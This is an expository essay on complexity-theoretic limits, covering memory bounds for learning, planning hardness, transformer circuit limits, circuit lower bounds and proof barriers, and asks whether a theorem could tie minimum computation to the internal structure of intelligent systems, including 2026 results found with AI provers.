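Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that no method can solve this problem with both few examples and little memory. For n switches, a learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. With 1,000 switches, the answer takes 1,000 bits to write down, but the threshold is 40,000 bits, and a careful version of Gaussian elimination needs about n²/4, or 250,000 bits. With a million switches, the answer fits into 125 kilobytes, but the threshold is 5 gigabytes.

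The exact theorem is that for any c below 1/20 there is some α > 0 such that a learner with at most cn² bits of memory and at most 2^(αn) examples finds the right set with probability at most a constant times 2^(−αn). Because the theorem doesn't give a value for α, we can't use it to calculate how many examples a particular n requires. The bound is unconditional, and it holds even if the learner has unlimited time to process each example.

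The proof is easiest to follow for a learner that remembers only equations it knows to be true. Suppose it has to learn n/5 independent equations, and consider one memory state that stores a particular set of them. The learner gets closer to that state only when it sees an example from a family containing at most 2^(2n/5) of the 2^n possible settings. This happens with probability at most 2^(−3n/5) at each step, and it has to happen n/5 times. The chance of ever reaching that state is therefore about 2^(−3n²/25), and having 2^(αn) examples raises it only slightly if α is small. To have a good chance of reaching at least one such state, the learner needs roughly 2^(3n²/25) such states, which takes 0.12n² bits of memory.

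The hard part is extending this to learners that store something other than equations. Raz showed that a learner that stores only equations can simulate any other, but doing so takes many more states, so the constant in the final bound is smaller.

The argument works because the learner can't look at an old example again unless it has stored it. The known bounds are much weaker for programs that can reread their input freely. Raz notes that nobody had proved a quadratic lower bound on their running time, even when they have very little memory. But Garg, Raz and Tal proved in 2019 that a learner that goes through the same examples twice still needs either memory of order n^1.5 or a number of examples that grows exponentially with √n. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) improves this to tight bounds for any fixed number of passes.

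Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, consider a learner that meets k tasks one after another and then takes a test. In each task it must find a rule that is "probably approximately correct", meaning it very likely makes few mistakes on new examples. They proved, again unconditionally, that in the worst case the learner needs about k times as much memory as for a single task. If one task needs a megabyte, a thousand need about a gigabyte. In the worst case the tasks have nothing useful in common, unlike learning Portuguese after Spanish, where there is much less new to remember. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the argument that worst-case bounds are often a poor guide to practical progress, especially in machine learning.

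Both results limit a system only while it is learning. Once it knows which switches control the lamp, n bits are enough, so a network that learned this during training doesn't need n²/25 bits to use it. A theorem about finished agents could use Raz's bound only if the definition of general intelligence required them to learn such things after training. Some learning of this kind seems necessary, such as finding out what each button does in Yamin and colleagues' lifts, where the wires may have been swapped. But hardly anyone could find the right switches among a thousand just by watching the lamp, and we still consider people generally intelligent.

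### Time for planning

The standard mathematical form of planning is the Markov decision process. Like the environment in Richens and colleagues' theorem, it has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, but it also has a reward for each step. The planner receives a full description of the process and must find the policy with the highest expected reward.

If the agent always sees the state, finding the best actions is fairly easy. An algorithm can start from the last step and work backward, calculating the best action in each state from the values already found for the step after it. With 100 states, 5 actions and 50 steps, this takes about 100 × 5 × 100 × 50 = 2.5 million multiplications.

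If the agent sees only part of the state, its best action may depend on everything it has observed. With two possible observations per step, a ten-step policy has to cover 1,023 situations, and with two actions there are 2^1,023 such policies. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that this version of the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time.

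Suppose a door has 50 switches and a list of 200 conditions, each of the form "switch 3 is up, or switch 17 is down, or switch 40 is up". A random device selects one condition, and the door opens if the switches meet it. An agent that can see the selected condition only has to set one switch correctly. An agent that can't see it must meet all 200 conditions to be sure of getting through. Finding such a setting is a case of satisfiability, a standard problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. There are about 10^15 settings, and no known method is fast on every list of conditions. If the agent and a random device take turns setting the switches, and the agent sees each of the device's settings, the agent needs a plan that works for every outcome, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete.

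Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that even after unlimited preparation, an agent most likely can't follow an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory at each step. This is close to the lower bound on computation needed for a theorem about finished agents. But the result is conditional, because nobody has proved that PSPACE contains any problem that a program can't solve in polynomial time.

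Some results for harder versions of planning are unconditional. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves that no program can determine, for every partially observed process with no fixed end, whether some policy reaches a given total reward. When several agents have to coordinate and each sees only part of the state, planning provably takes more than polynomial time, even over a limited number of steps.

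These results depend heavily on how well the agent must perform. If each of the door's conditions involves three different switches, a random setting meets any one of them with probability 7/8. An agent that may fall short of the best possible chance by 1/8 can therefore set the switches at random. In other processes, planning can be hard even when the required performance is low. *On the complexity of partially observed Markov decision processes* shows that if the agent observes nothing, even finding a very weak approximation to the best strategy is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

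Another option is to compare an agent only with policies it could store. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best small policy is complete for a class between NP and PSPACE. This problem is probably easier than finding the best policy of any size, but probably still too hard to solve quickly in every case.

### Functions that hide a key

Learning can take too long even when memory and data are plentiful. As Fortnow recalls in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026), Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that a method that could learn circuits in general would break cryptography.

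Suppose a cipher uses a random 128-bit key to choose a function that a small circuit can compute. If the cipher is secure, no feasible program without the key can distinguish the function's outputs from coin tosses. Now give a fast learner many random inputs, with one bit of the output for each. If it could predict that bit for new inputs 51% of the time, we could use it to distinguish the outputs from coin tosses, because nothing predicts coin tosses that well. So if secure ciphers of this kind exist, no fast learner works for every small circuit.

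Each example rules out about half of the remaining keys, so 140 examples are usually enough to leave only the right one. But finding it by trial would mean going through up to 3.4 × 10^38 keys. Parity learning is difficult because of the memory it needs, since the calculation is easy for a learner with enough memory.

*From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) proved a similar result for learning to imitate an unknown shallow neural network (one with few layers) from its inputs and outputs. This is hard even if the inputs follow a bell curve, so the difficulty doesn't depend on strange inputs. The proof assumes that there is a pseudorandom generator (a program that stretches a short random key into a long string that looks random) in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the key.

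Fortnow studied models that give probabilities instead of definite answers, as language models do. Suppose a generator stretches a 128-bit key into 1,000 bits. A predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin has a log loss of 1,000 bits. A predictor that knew the generator and had unlimited time could consider every key and keep its loss to about 128 bits. Fortnow proved that if an efficient model does at least as well as the fair-coin predictor, and never gives any string too small a probability, then its predictions must be almost the same as that predictor's. An efficient model that meets the probability condition can therefore do essentially no better than treat the bits as random.

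The best possible score may therefore be the wrong standard for defining general intelligence. Solomonoff's mixture would lose little more than the length of the key and the generator's program, and no feasible system could come close to that score. Smith's definition avoids the problem by comparing a system only with competitors that run in polynomial time.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

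A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, passes all the text so far through a fixed series of layers to produce the next token (a word or piece of a word). Fortnow estimates that the leading models have about a hundred layers. Each layer does many calculations in parallel but only a few in sequence. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in a class called TC0. These are the functions that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute with gates that count their inputs.

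Suppose five cups go through a list of shuffles, each of which rearranges all five. Finding their final order is probably outside TC0 if the list can be any length, although nobody has proved it. In practice, a hundred layers may still be plenty, because we can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, halving the list each round until one shuffle remains. A list of a million shuffles takes 20 rounds, and a leading model can read about a million tokens at once.

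The limit matters more for problems with no known shortcut of this kind. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning when actions have chance outcomes and the planner can observe the full state is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, so dividing the work among many processors probably can't make it very fast. If so, a network with a fixed number of layers can't find the best plan for every such problem, whatever its weights are. Very fast parallel methods do exist when the outcome of every action is certain.

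Intermediate reasoning steps remove this limit. A model that writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle needs only the last order and the next shuffle to work out the new order. Fortnow makes the general argument with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A circuit of very small depth can calculate the machine's next state from its current one, so a network that writes out the states one after another can compute anything that a polynomial-time program can. The network needs to keep only the latest state, so the states it writes needn't fill up the text it can read. Leading models can also write and run a program, which is how they multiply large numbers.

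The theorem therefore applies only to a single pass, and it doesn't limit a model that can write down intermediate results and use them in later passes. If the assumption about parallel computing holds, any transformer that solves such planning problems at every size must spread the work over several passes or hand it to a program. This constrains its structure only slightly, because the steps could still involve a world model, a search or something else.

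Fortnow's argument concerns what a network with suitable weights could do, but training might not find those weights. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, found that many sceptical arguments about language models are really about what training can achieve. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that human-level language requires a world model, which language models lack. A large enough network can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so Guerzhoy reads LeCun's argument as a claim that language models can't learn a world model from text.

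### A theorem about human-like behaviour

One theorem about learning directly concerns human-like intelligence. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they formally prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are at best "decoys".

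Their formal problem is called AI-by-Learning. A method receives a number K and can draw samples from a distribution D of situations paired with human behaviour. It must find an algorithm A, with a description of at most K bits, that satisfies

> Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation drawn from D, n is its size, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the behaviours that suit s. The right side is the success rate of random choice plus a margin ε(n), which may be as small as 1/n^d for some fixed d. The method also needs to succeed only with a probability of the same order as this margin. If one of four possible replies is suitable, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², the algorithm has to be right 25.01% of the time. This standard is very low for human-like behaviour, which makes the claim of intractability strong.

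The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a number k and a way of sampling pairs (x, y), where x is a string of bits and y is a single bit. The input is guaranteed to fall into one of two cases. Either some efficient program of size at most k always predicts y from x, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to determine which. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a hardness result from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), which implies that a fast solution would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP, including the door with its 200 conditions.

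Suppose there were a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

- Treat each x as a situation, and its y as the only suitable behaviour.
- Run the method with K = k and test the program it returns on fresh samples.
- If a perfect program exists, the method has a fair chance of returning one that beats a coin toss, so a few repetitions will reveal it.
- If no program of size k beats a coin toss, every program it returns will fail the test.

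The test takes little computation. For a margin of 1%, 100,000 samples are enough, since a program that only guesses will almost always score between 49.5% and 50.5%. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore contradict the widely held assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast randomised methods. The theorem depends on this assumption, and it bounds the time needed to learn.

### The distribution in the proof

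Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objected that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal account but may be any distribution that a program can sample efficiently in the proof. The reduction gives the learning method pairs from Hirahara's problem, and a method that learns human behaviour needn't work on those pairs. The proof therefore shows that no fast method learns every such distribution, which leaves open whether some fast method learns the human one.

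Guerzhoy illustrates this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "human-like behaviour" with "labelling ImageNet photographs" throughout the proof, its mathematics stays the same. The proof would then show that no network can feasibly learn to label these photographs, but networks have been doing this since 2012.

Repairing the proof would first require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Real behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, for instance, and natural images have regularities at every scale, so we can exclude most distributions in advance. A learning method may also have built-in preferences that suit this structure, as convolutional networks do for images, and these may make learning feasible where a blind search would fail.

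Another difficulty with a single distribution is that, if some good program exists for it at a given size, a method that ignores the samples and prints that program solves the problem immediately. Complexity theory can only bound how the required time and memory grow over an endless series of cases, so a repaired theorem would have to specify what larger and larger human situations are like.

Guerzhoy considered one possible repair, which is to look for a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can carry out algorithms, and perhaps some of those algorithms are hard to work out from their output, as ciphers are. But people have little working memory and usually write down intermediate steps, which makes the algorithm easier to learn if the notes are in the data. If the notes are missing, the task may be hard for an uninteresting reason. For example, no system can predict messages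 encrypted with a secret random pad, and we don't expect people to either. People may also use only well-known algorithms, in which case the training data may contain code for them.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original theorem. In June of that year, Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* reported on a new paper by van Rooij and Guest. It quoted van Rooij as saying that training can never bring AI systems to human-level cognition, but it contains no new argument about the distribution. Guerzhoy is right on the central point, and the theorem doesn't establish its main claim.

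### Hard cases and the world as it is

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that, for any finite list of tasks, requiring a system to succeed on every distribution of those tasks is equivalent to requiring it to succeed on the hardest one. Suppose a system scores 0.95, 0.9 and 0.02 on three tasks. Its average score depends on how often each task comes up, and it is lowest when only the third one does. Its guaranteed score over all distributions is therefore 0.02, however good it is at the other tasks.

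Even within a class of hard problems, typical cases may be easy. P ≠ NP, the standard assumption that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time solution, concerns the worst case. It could be true even if random instances of NP problems are almost always easy. Nobody has ruled this out, although Hirahara observed that a slightly stronger version of his theorem would.

Raz's theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it applies to a randomly chosen set of switches. The cryptographic results likewise apply to randomly chosen keys. Nearly every problem in these classes is hard, but the classes themselves may rarely occur in nature. Natural outcomes seldom depend on whether an odd number of a thousand conditions hold. People create such hard problems on purpose when they encrypt messages, but a system that can't read other people's encrypted messages may still be as intelligent as a person.

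Guerzhoy also argues from evolution. The Earth is a physical system that produced organisms with human-level language. If producing them were computationally intractable, then either problems thought to be hard would have fast solutions or something exponentially unlikely would have happened on Earth. This is a good reason to doubt that human-level intelligence is intractable in principle. It is weaker evidence about what engineers can do, because evolution may have used far more computation than they have available. Evolution also didn't have to learn from recorded human behaviour, which is the task in van Rooij and colleagues' theorem.

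Present AI systems provide more direct evidence, because a system that performs a task shows that the time and memory it uses are enough, whatever the worst case requires. Fortnow lists translation, computer vision, Go, protein folding and automated programming among the areas where machine learning has succeeded. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a June post on the Computational Complexity blog, argues that AI is delivering most of the practical benefits that P = NP would bring, while encryption remains secure. We would expect this if the useful problems have structure that learning can exploit and well-designed ciphers don't.

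Language models also bear on the AI-by-Learning problem as van Rooij and colleagues stated it. The problem requires a system to beat random choice by only a tiny margin. If the situation is a piece of human text and the behaviour is the next word, current models beat it by a huge one. A sceptic can fairly reply that this is far from human-like cognition, but then the formal problem doesn't capture what the sceptic cares about. No finite system can refute a statement about unlimited sizes, but this also means that the theorem sets no limit on a system of any particular size.

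Evidence from existing systems can only lower our estimate of the minimum time and memory needed. By Fortnow's figures, the leading models have about a trillion parameters, and training them takes months and hundreds of trillions of tokens. What these models can do therefore requires no more than that, but no theorem rules out a system that does the same with a thousandth of the parameters.

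## Why cost and structure are hard to prove together

A joint theorem would cover every program within a budget and show that each one that performs well has the required structure. We can also put this the other way round:

> No program that lacks structure S and stays within budget B reaches level L.

In this form, the theorem is a lower bound on the computation needed without S. Suppose a planner can handle some class of environments with a million steps per decision, while the best system without a planner needs a billion. Any system that succeeds under a limit between these two figures must have a planner. Under a lower limit no system succeeds, and under a higher one the planner is optional. Building the planner proves the first figure, but proving the second requires showing that every program without a planner, including kinds nobody has thought of, needs at least a billion steps.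 A lower bound like this is necessary for any structure that lookup tables lack, because a large enough table can reach any level of performance on a finite test without that structure.

Some of the obstacles are theorems, so better techniques can't remove them. Rice's theorem and Legg's limit on certifying predictors are examples, although they restrict what we can establish about single programs and don't rule out a theorem about all programs. Other obstacles only reflect what mathematicians have proved so far, and some of these changed in late 2026.

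### Lower bounds close to the size of the input

Complexity theorists often measure computation by the number of two-input logic gates in a circuit. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) explains that a circuit of roughly T log T gates can do whatever a standard model of a computer does in T steps, so a lower bound on gates also gives a lower bound on the number of steps a program needs.

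Almost every function needs a very large circuit. For example, there are 2^1,048,576 functions that assign a 0 or 1 to each 20-bit input. Describing a gate takes 4 bits for its type, plus enough bits to name its two inputs, so about 1,012,000 bits can describe any circuit of 30,000 gates. Such circuits can compute at most about 2^1,012,000 functions, a negligible share of them all. But this counting argument doesn't identify any particular function that needs a large circuit.

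For specific functions that a program can compute in polynomial time, the best lower bound at the start of November 2026 was about 3.5n gates for n input bits. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Mishra and Santhanam. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) calls gate elimination the most successful technique for such bounds. Gate elimination fixes one input to 0 or 1, which makes some gates redundant. If this always removes at least three gates and leaves the same kind of problem with one input fewer, repeating it shows that the original circuit had at least about 3n gates. Proving a bound that exceeds every fixed multiple of n this way would require removing more and more gates per input as n grows.

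A larger bound appeared later that month in a paper on matrix multiplication by an OpenAI model. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it while reading the proof. Checking whether a list contains a repeated item takes at least n(log n)^a gates, for some constant a above 0. This is a breakthrough on a question from the early 1970s, but the bound is still small. If a were 1, the extra factor for a billion-bit input would be about 30. If we convert gates into running time, the bound exceeds the time needed to read the input only if a is above 1.

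Lower bounds for arithmetic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers, have advanced further. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Earlier that month, Chukhin and colleagues had proved that either a version of VP ≠ VNP holds or some problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time need nearly the largest possible logic circuits. The new proofs establish the first alternative, so the question about logic circuits remains open.

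The OpenAI paper on matrices proves that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, as the Russian report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains. For n = 1,000, that is about 2.8 million, compared with a billion multiplications for the textbook method. In Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson is most surprised that anyone could prove an exponent above 2, the minimum needed to write down the n² entries of the answer.

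These bounds apply to exact calculations with one correct answer. An intelligent system may never need to multiply arbitrary matrices exactly, and in most environments many different actions are good enough.

### Three barriers to stronger bounds

Three results explain why familiar methods haven't settled questions such as P versus NP. Each concerns a type of proof, so none implies that the bounds are false or unprovable.

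**Relativisation** limits proofs that treat programs as black boxes. In Legg's opposite-sequence argument, for example, a program runs a predictor and outputs the opposite of each guess, so the predictor's internal workings don't matter. Such arguments usually still work if every program can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers one type of question in a single step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which it doesn't. The first answers any question that a program could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, which makes P and NP equal. The second holds a secret list of passwords. Checking a proposed password takes one question, but finding out whether the list contains any n-bit password may take 2^n questions. An argument that works with every oracle therefore can't settle whether P equals NP.

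**Natural proofs** are a type of argument that Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described in the 1990s. To show that a function needs a large circuit, mathematicians often find a property that the function has and that all functions with small circuits lack. The proof is natural if many functions have the property and a program can check for it reasonably quickly from a full table of the function's outputs. Such a program could also distinguish random functions, which often have the property, from a cipher with a hidden key, which lacks the property because its circuit is small. No feasible program can do this for a strong enough cipher, so if such ciphers exist, natural proofs can't show that a function needs a large circuit.

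**Algebrisation** limits a technique from around 1990 that gets past some oracle arguments by replacing logic with arithmetic. "x and not y" becomes x(1 − y), which gives the right answer for 0 and 1 but also accepts other numbers. With x = 3 and y = 5, it gives −12, which has no logical meaning, but checking such values at random points exposes most errors in a long calculation. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the idea of an oracle to include a polynomial that agrees with it on 0s and 1s. The technique still works with these extended oracles, but P equals NP with some of them and not with others, so the technique alone can't settle whether P equals NP.

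The results of 2026 don't overturn these barriers, but they show that lower bounds that long resisted proof can be proved. Root.cz reports that Aaronson now feels, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. *The Weak Rank Principle* (2026) identifies a further limit on methods. One can prove that a function f needs more than s gates by refuting the statement that some circuit of s gates computes it. The paper shows that in a proof system that only manipulates polynomial equations modulo 2, these refutations are extremely long for every f, once s is a large enough power of n. Mathematicians can use much stronger systems, so this too restricts only one method.

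A proof of P ≠ NP would still be far from a theorem covering both minimum computation and internal structure, because it wouldn't show how a system that solves ordinary cases must work.

### Assumptions that failed in October 2026

Because unconditional bounds are so weak, researchers often rely on assumptions about hard problems. In October 2026, AI systems helped refute three of the best-known ones:

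| Problem | Time assumed necessary | Time now known to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM: do any three of n numbers add up to 0? | about n² | n^1.9992 |
| All-pairs shortest paths: how far apart are every two points in a network of n points? | about n³ | n^2.9995 |
| 3-SAT: can n switches meet a list of conditions, each involving three of them? | 2^(cn) for some c > 0 | 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) |

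Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted the first two assumptions with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. The savings are tiny. For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.02, so ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method saves less than 2% of the time. But the assumption was that no algorithm could save any fixed power of n, and many lower bounds for other problems depended on it.

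The arguments connecting these problems are still valid. A proof that problem B is hard if problem A is hard also turns a fast method for B into a fast method for A. Researchers had developed such connections to prove hardness, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams used them to speed up many other problems at once.

The assumption about 3-SAT was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) showed that many lower bounds based on ETH still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). Under SH, no algorithm solves every satisfiability problem of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any constant ε above 0. If a proof from ETH ruled out a running time of 2^(o(√n)), the corresponding proof from SH typically rules out 2^(n^0.49). Brunner and colleagues also suggest weaker hypotheses in case SH fails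 too. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) uses a different assumption, which implies that the power of n needed to find k mutually linked points in a network of n points can't stay fixed as k grows.

Cryptographic assumptions may also be at risk. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he was "virtually certain" that AI labs had results that would break some current cryptography, although he didn't know which. The safest theorems would assume only that some secure cipher exists, because breaking a particular cipher would not refute that. By contrast, one slightly faster algorithm was enough to refute an assumption about an exact exponent.

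### When there is no fastest program

A theorem about the most efficient intelligent system applies only if such a system exists. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some computable problems have no fastest program. For one such problem, any program that takes T(n) steps can be replaced by one that takes at most log₂ T(n) steps on all but finitely many inputs. If the original takes 2^1,024 steps on some sufficiently long input, the replacement takes at most 1,024, and the replacement's own replacement may take only 10. Every replacement can be improved in the same way, although each improvement may begin only at longer inputs.

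Blum constructed his problem for the proof, and ordinary tasks are probably not like it. His theorem is an obstacle in principle only to claims about unlimited inputs. In a finite test where computation is counted in whole steps, some successful program takes the fewest steps, if any program succeeds.

In 1973 Leonid Levin gave a partial answer for problems with unlimited inputs and solutions that are easy to check. Levin search runs all programs side by side, gives each ℓ-bit program about 2^(−ℓ) of the time, and checks every answer. If an ℓ-bit program finds a solution in t steps, Levin search finds one in roughly 2^ℓ × t steps, plus the time for checking. For any given program, the factor 2^ℓ doesn't grow with the input, so no method is faster than Levin search by more than a constant factor. That constant can be enormous. If a 50-bit program takes one second, Levin search may take 36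 million years.

Levin search is a short program with no built-in model of any particular world, yet it is within a constant factor of the best method for every problem of this type. A structure theorem that ignores constant factors must therefore apply to Levin search too. Because Levin search runs every program, the fact that one of them has a world model is a poor reason to say that Levin search has one. To be useful, a structure theorem must limit computation enough to exclude this kind of search.

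### Different solutions and hidden structure

Even under a tight limit on computation, good programs may have little in common. Merge sort repeatedly splits a list in half and merges the sorted parts, while heapsort arranges the items in a tree. To sort a million items, merge sort needs at most about 20 million comparisons and heapsort about 40 million. A limit of 40 million therefore allows both, so neither the halving nor the tree is necessary. Likewise, Flint's system that adjusts a plan without storing an overall world model becomes a counterexample once the limit is high enough to allow its extra computation.

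A structure can also be present but practically impossible to find. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its workings are hard to understand. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can hide everything about every program except its behaviour. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed that a weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible under certain cryptographic assumptions. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, no feasible test can reliably tell their obfuscated versions apart.

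Suppose we take a large planning controller and a table with the same behaviour, pad the shorter program to the length of the longer one, and obfuscate both. Any feasible test for planners will almost always give the same result on the two obfuscated programs. If obfuscation doesn't remove the planner from the controller or add one to the table, that result must be wrong for one of them.

This doesn't rule out a joint theorem. If such a theorem holds, no program within the budget can match the planner's performance without containing a planner, so the table must exceed the budget. An engineer could then infer from the performance of a system within the budget that it contains a planner, but might be unable to find the planner or read its goal. Ordinary training doesn't aim to obfuscate a network, so real systems may be easier to examine than this worst case.

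### Bounds without numbers

Many lower bounds describe only how the required computation grows with input size. A bound of "at least proportional to n²" doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, and may apply only to inputs above some unknown size. A growth rate alone therefore doesn't establish a minimum amount of computation for human-level intelligence.

The refutation of ETH has the same limitation as an upper bound. For problems whose number of conditions is proportional to the number of switches, n, Chukhin and colleagues give the algorithm's running time as 2^(O(n/√log n)), which leaves the constant in the exponent unspecified. If the exponent is 10n/√log₂ n, the algorithm beats trying all 2^n settings only when there are more than 2^100 switches. If the constant is 2 instead of 10, it is faster whenever there are more than 16 switches.

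Lower bounds can sometimes be proved with explicit constants, as in the bound for matrices. In a 2002 paper, Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved that a circuit needs at least 10^125 gates to decide the truth of every sentence of up to 610 symbols in a certain logical language. That problem is far harder than anything people need to solve in daily life, and nobody has a comparable bound for tasks that people can do.

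### Five ways to ask for less

Researchers can avoid some of these obstacles by proving a weaker theorem. One option is to fix the architecture. A possible statement, which nobody has proved, is:

> If a transformer with at most 100 layers and 10^12 parameters reaches level L in a single pass, then a linear decoder can recover the state of the world from at least one of its layers.

With a proof about one architecture, an engineer knows where to look for the structure, and strong lower bounds are easier to prove for restricted kinds of computation. But the result may not apply to the next architecture. For 3SUM, for example, mathematicians had proved that any decision tree limited to simple tests on three numbers at a time needs a depth of order n². Alman and Vassilevska Williams's algorithm uses hashing and matrix multiplication, which go beyond such tests, so the bound doesn't apply to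 it.

Another option is to ask for information instead of a mechanism. A modest joint theorem of this kind follows from Richens and colleagues' recovery map. Consider deterministic worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. Each of the 100 combinations of state and action can lead to any of the 20 states, which gives 20^100, or about 2^432, possible worlds. In at least 80% of them, an agent can get from any state to any other. The recovery map finds every transition exactly if a deterministic agent has a failure rate below 1 for goals up to depth 3. Two different worlds therefore can't share a successful policy. Since fewer than 2^421 programs have less than 421 bits, we get:

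> In more than 99.9% of these connected worlds, every successful agent's program has at least 421 bits, and its policy determines every transition.

The proof needs no assumption about hard problems and holds for any programming language. But 421 bits is a tiny program, the bound doesn't limit running time, and a lookup table can satisfy the theorem.

We can recover a more definite structure by considering only the smallest adequate system. The Myhill–Nerode theorem already provides an example:

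> Every deterministic machine that does the task with the fewest possible states is M* with its states renamed.

Requiring a system to be as small as possible rules out redundant parts and alternative designs that need more states. But training doesn't normally find the smallest possible network, and no general method finds the shortest program for a task. The shortest program may also rely on a search that is far too slow to use, as Legg's predictor with deadlines does. A practical version of this requirement would have to minimise some combination of length and running time.

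A hardness hypothesis gives much larger bounds on time. Take the door that opens only if its switches meet every condition on a list:

If the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, every program that finds a correct setting whenever one exists takes more than 2^(L^0.99) steps on at least one list, where L is the length of the list.

This bound is nearly exponential, but it applies to the worst case for long lists, and it limits how fast a program can run without showing what internal structure the program must have. One could get a result about structure too by assuming that programs without planners are slow at the task, but that is almost the same as assuming what the proof is meant to establish.

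The last option is to choose environments that make the proof possible. Suppose a plan consists of k choices between two actions, exactly one of the 2^k plans works, and the only way to identify it is to submit plans to a simulator that answers yes or no. Then:

> Any system that always chooses the working plan must test at least 2^k − 1 plans in the worst case.

For 20 choices, the system may need 1,048,575 tests to be sure which plan works. If it has tested fewer and every answer was no, at least two plans remain, and either could be the one that works. This theorem establishes a minimum of computation and a required structure together, because testing plans before choosing one is a form of search. But the proof works only because the system can't look inside the simulator, just as it couldn't look inside the oracle with the passwords. If it could, it might find a rule that identifies the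 right plan immediately. Real environments often have such regularities, and using them is much of what we mean by intelligence.

### What AI provers change

AI systems have made large mathematical advances much more common. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October 2026 alone, some of them with computer-checked proofs. The refutation of ETH later that month consisted of finding an algorithm, whereas the proofs of VP ≠ VNP rule out every small arithmetic circuit for some calculations. AI systems can therefore do more than refute conjectures, which matters because a joint theorem needs a proof about every possible program.

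Better provers are most likely to help with obstacles that reflect a lack of technique, such as weak lower bounds and unknown constants. They can't remove Blum's theorem or make a test distinguish programs that are provably indistinguishable. They may also refute more assumptions before proving unconditional bounds to replace them.

A prover still needs a precise statement. The Unique Games Conjecture, which an OpenAI model proved in October, had one. It concerns equations of the form x − y = b, where the numbers wrap around after a fixed prime p, as hours do on a clock. The conjecture is that even if some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1% is NP-hard for large enough p. Altair's inequality lacks a comparably precise definition of agent structure. If we define struct(π) as 1 for every policy, the inequality has a one-line proof, but we learn nothing about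 agents.

Proof-checking software such as Lean would accept that proof, because it checks only that a conclusion follows from the definitions. Even for well-defined problems, someone has to check that the formal statement matches what the researchers meant. The Lean version of the matrix bound excludes division, although the paper allows it. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version of the ETH refutation has a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but it is still strong enough. The gap between the formal statement and the intended meaning can be much larger for informal ideas, as in the dispute over whether van Rooij and colleagues' formal problem represents human-like behaviour.

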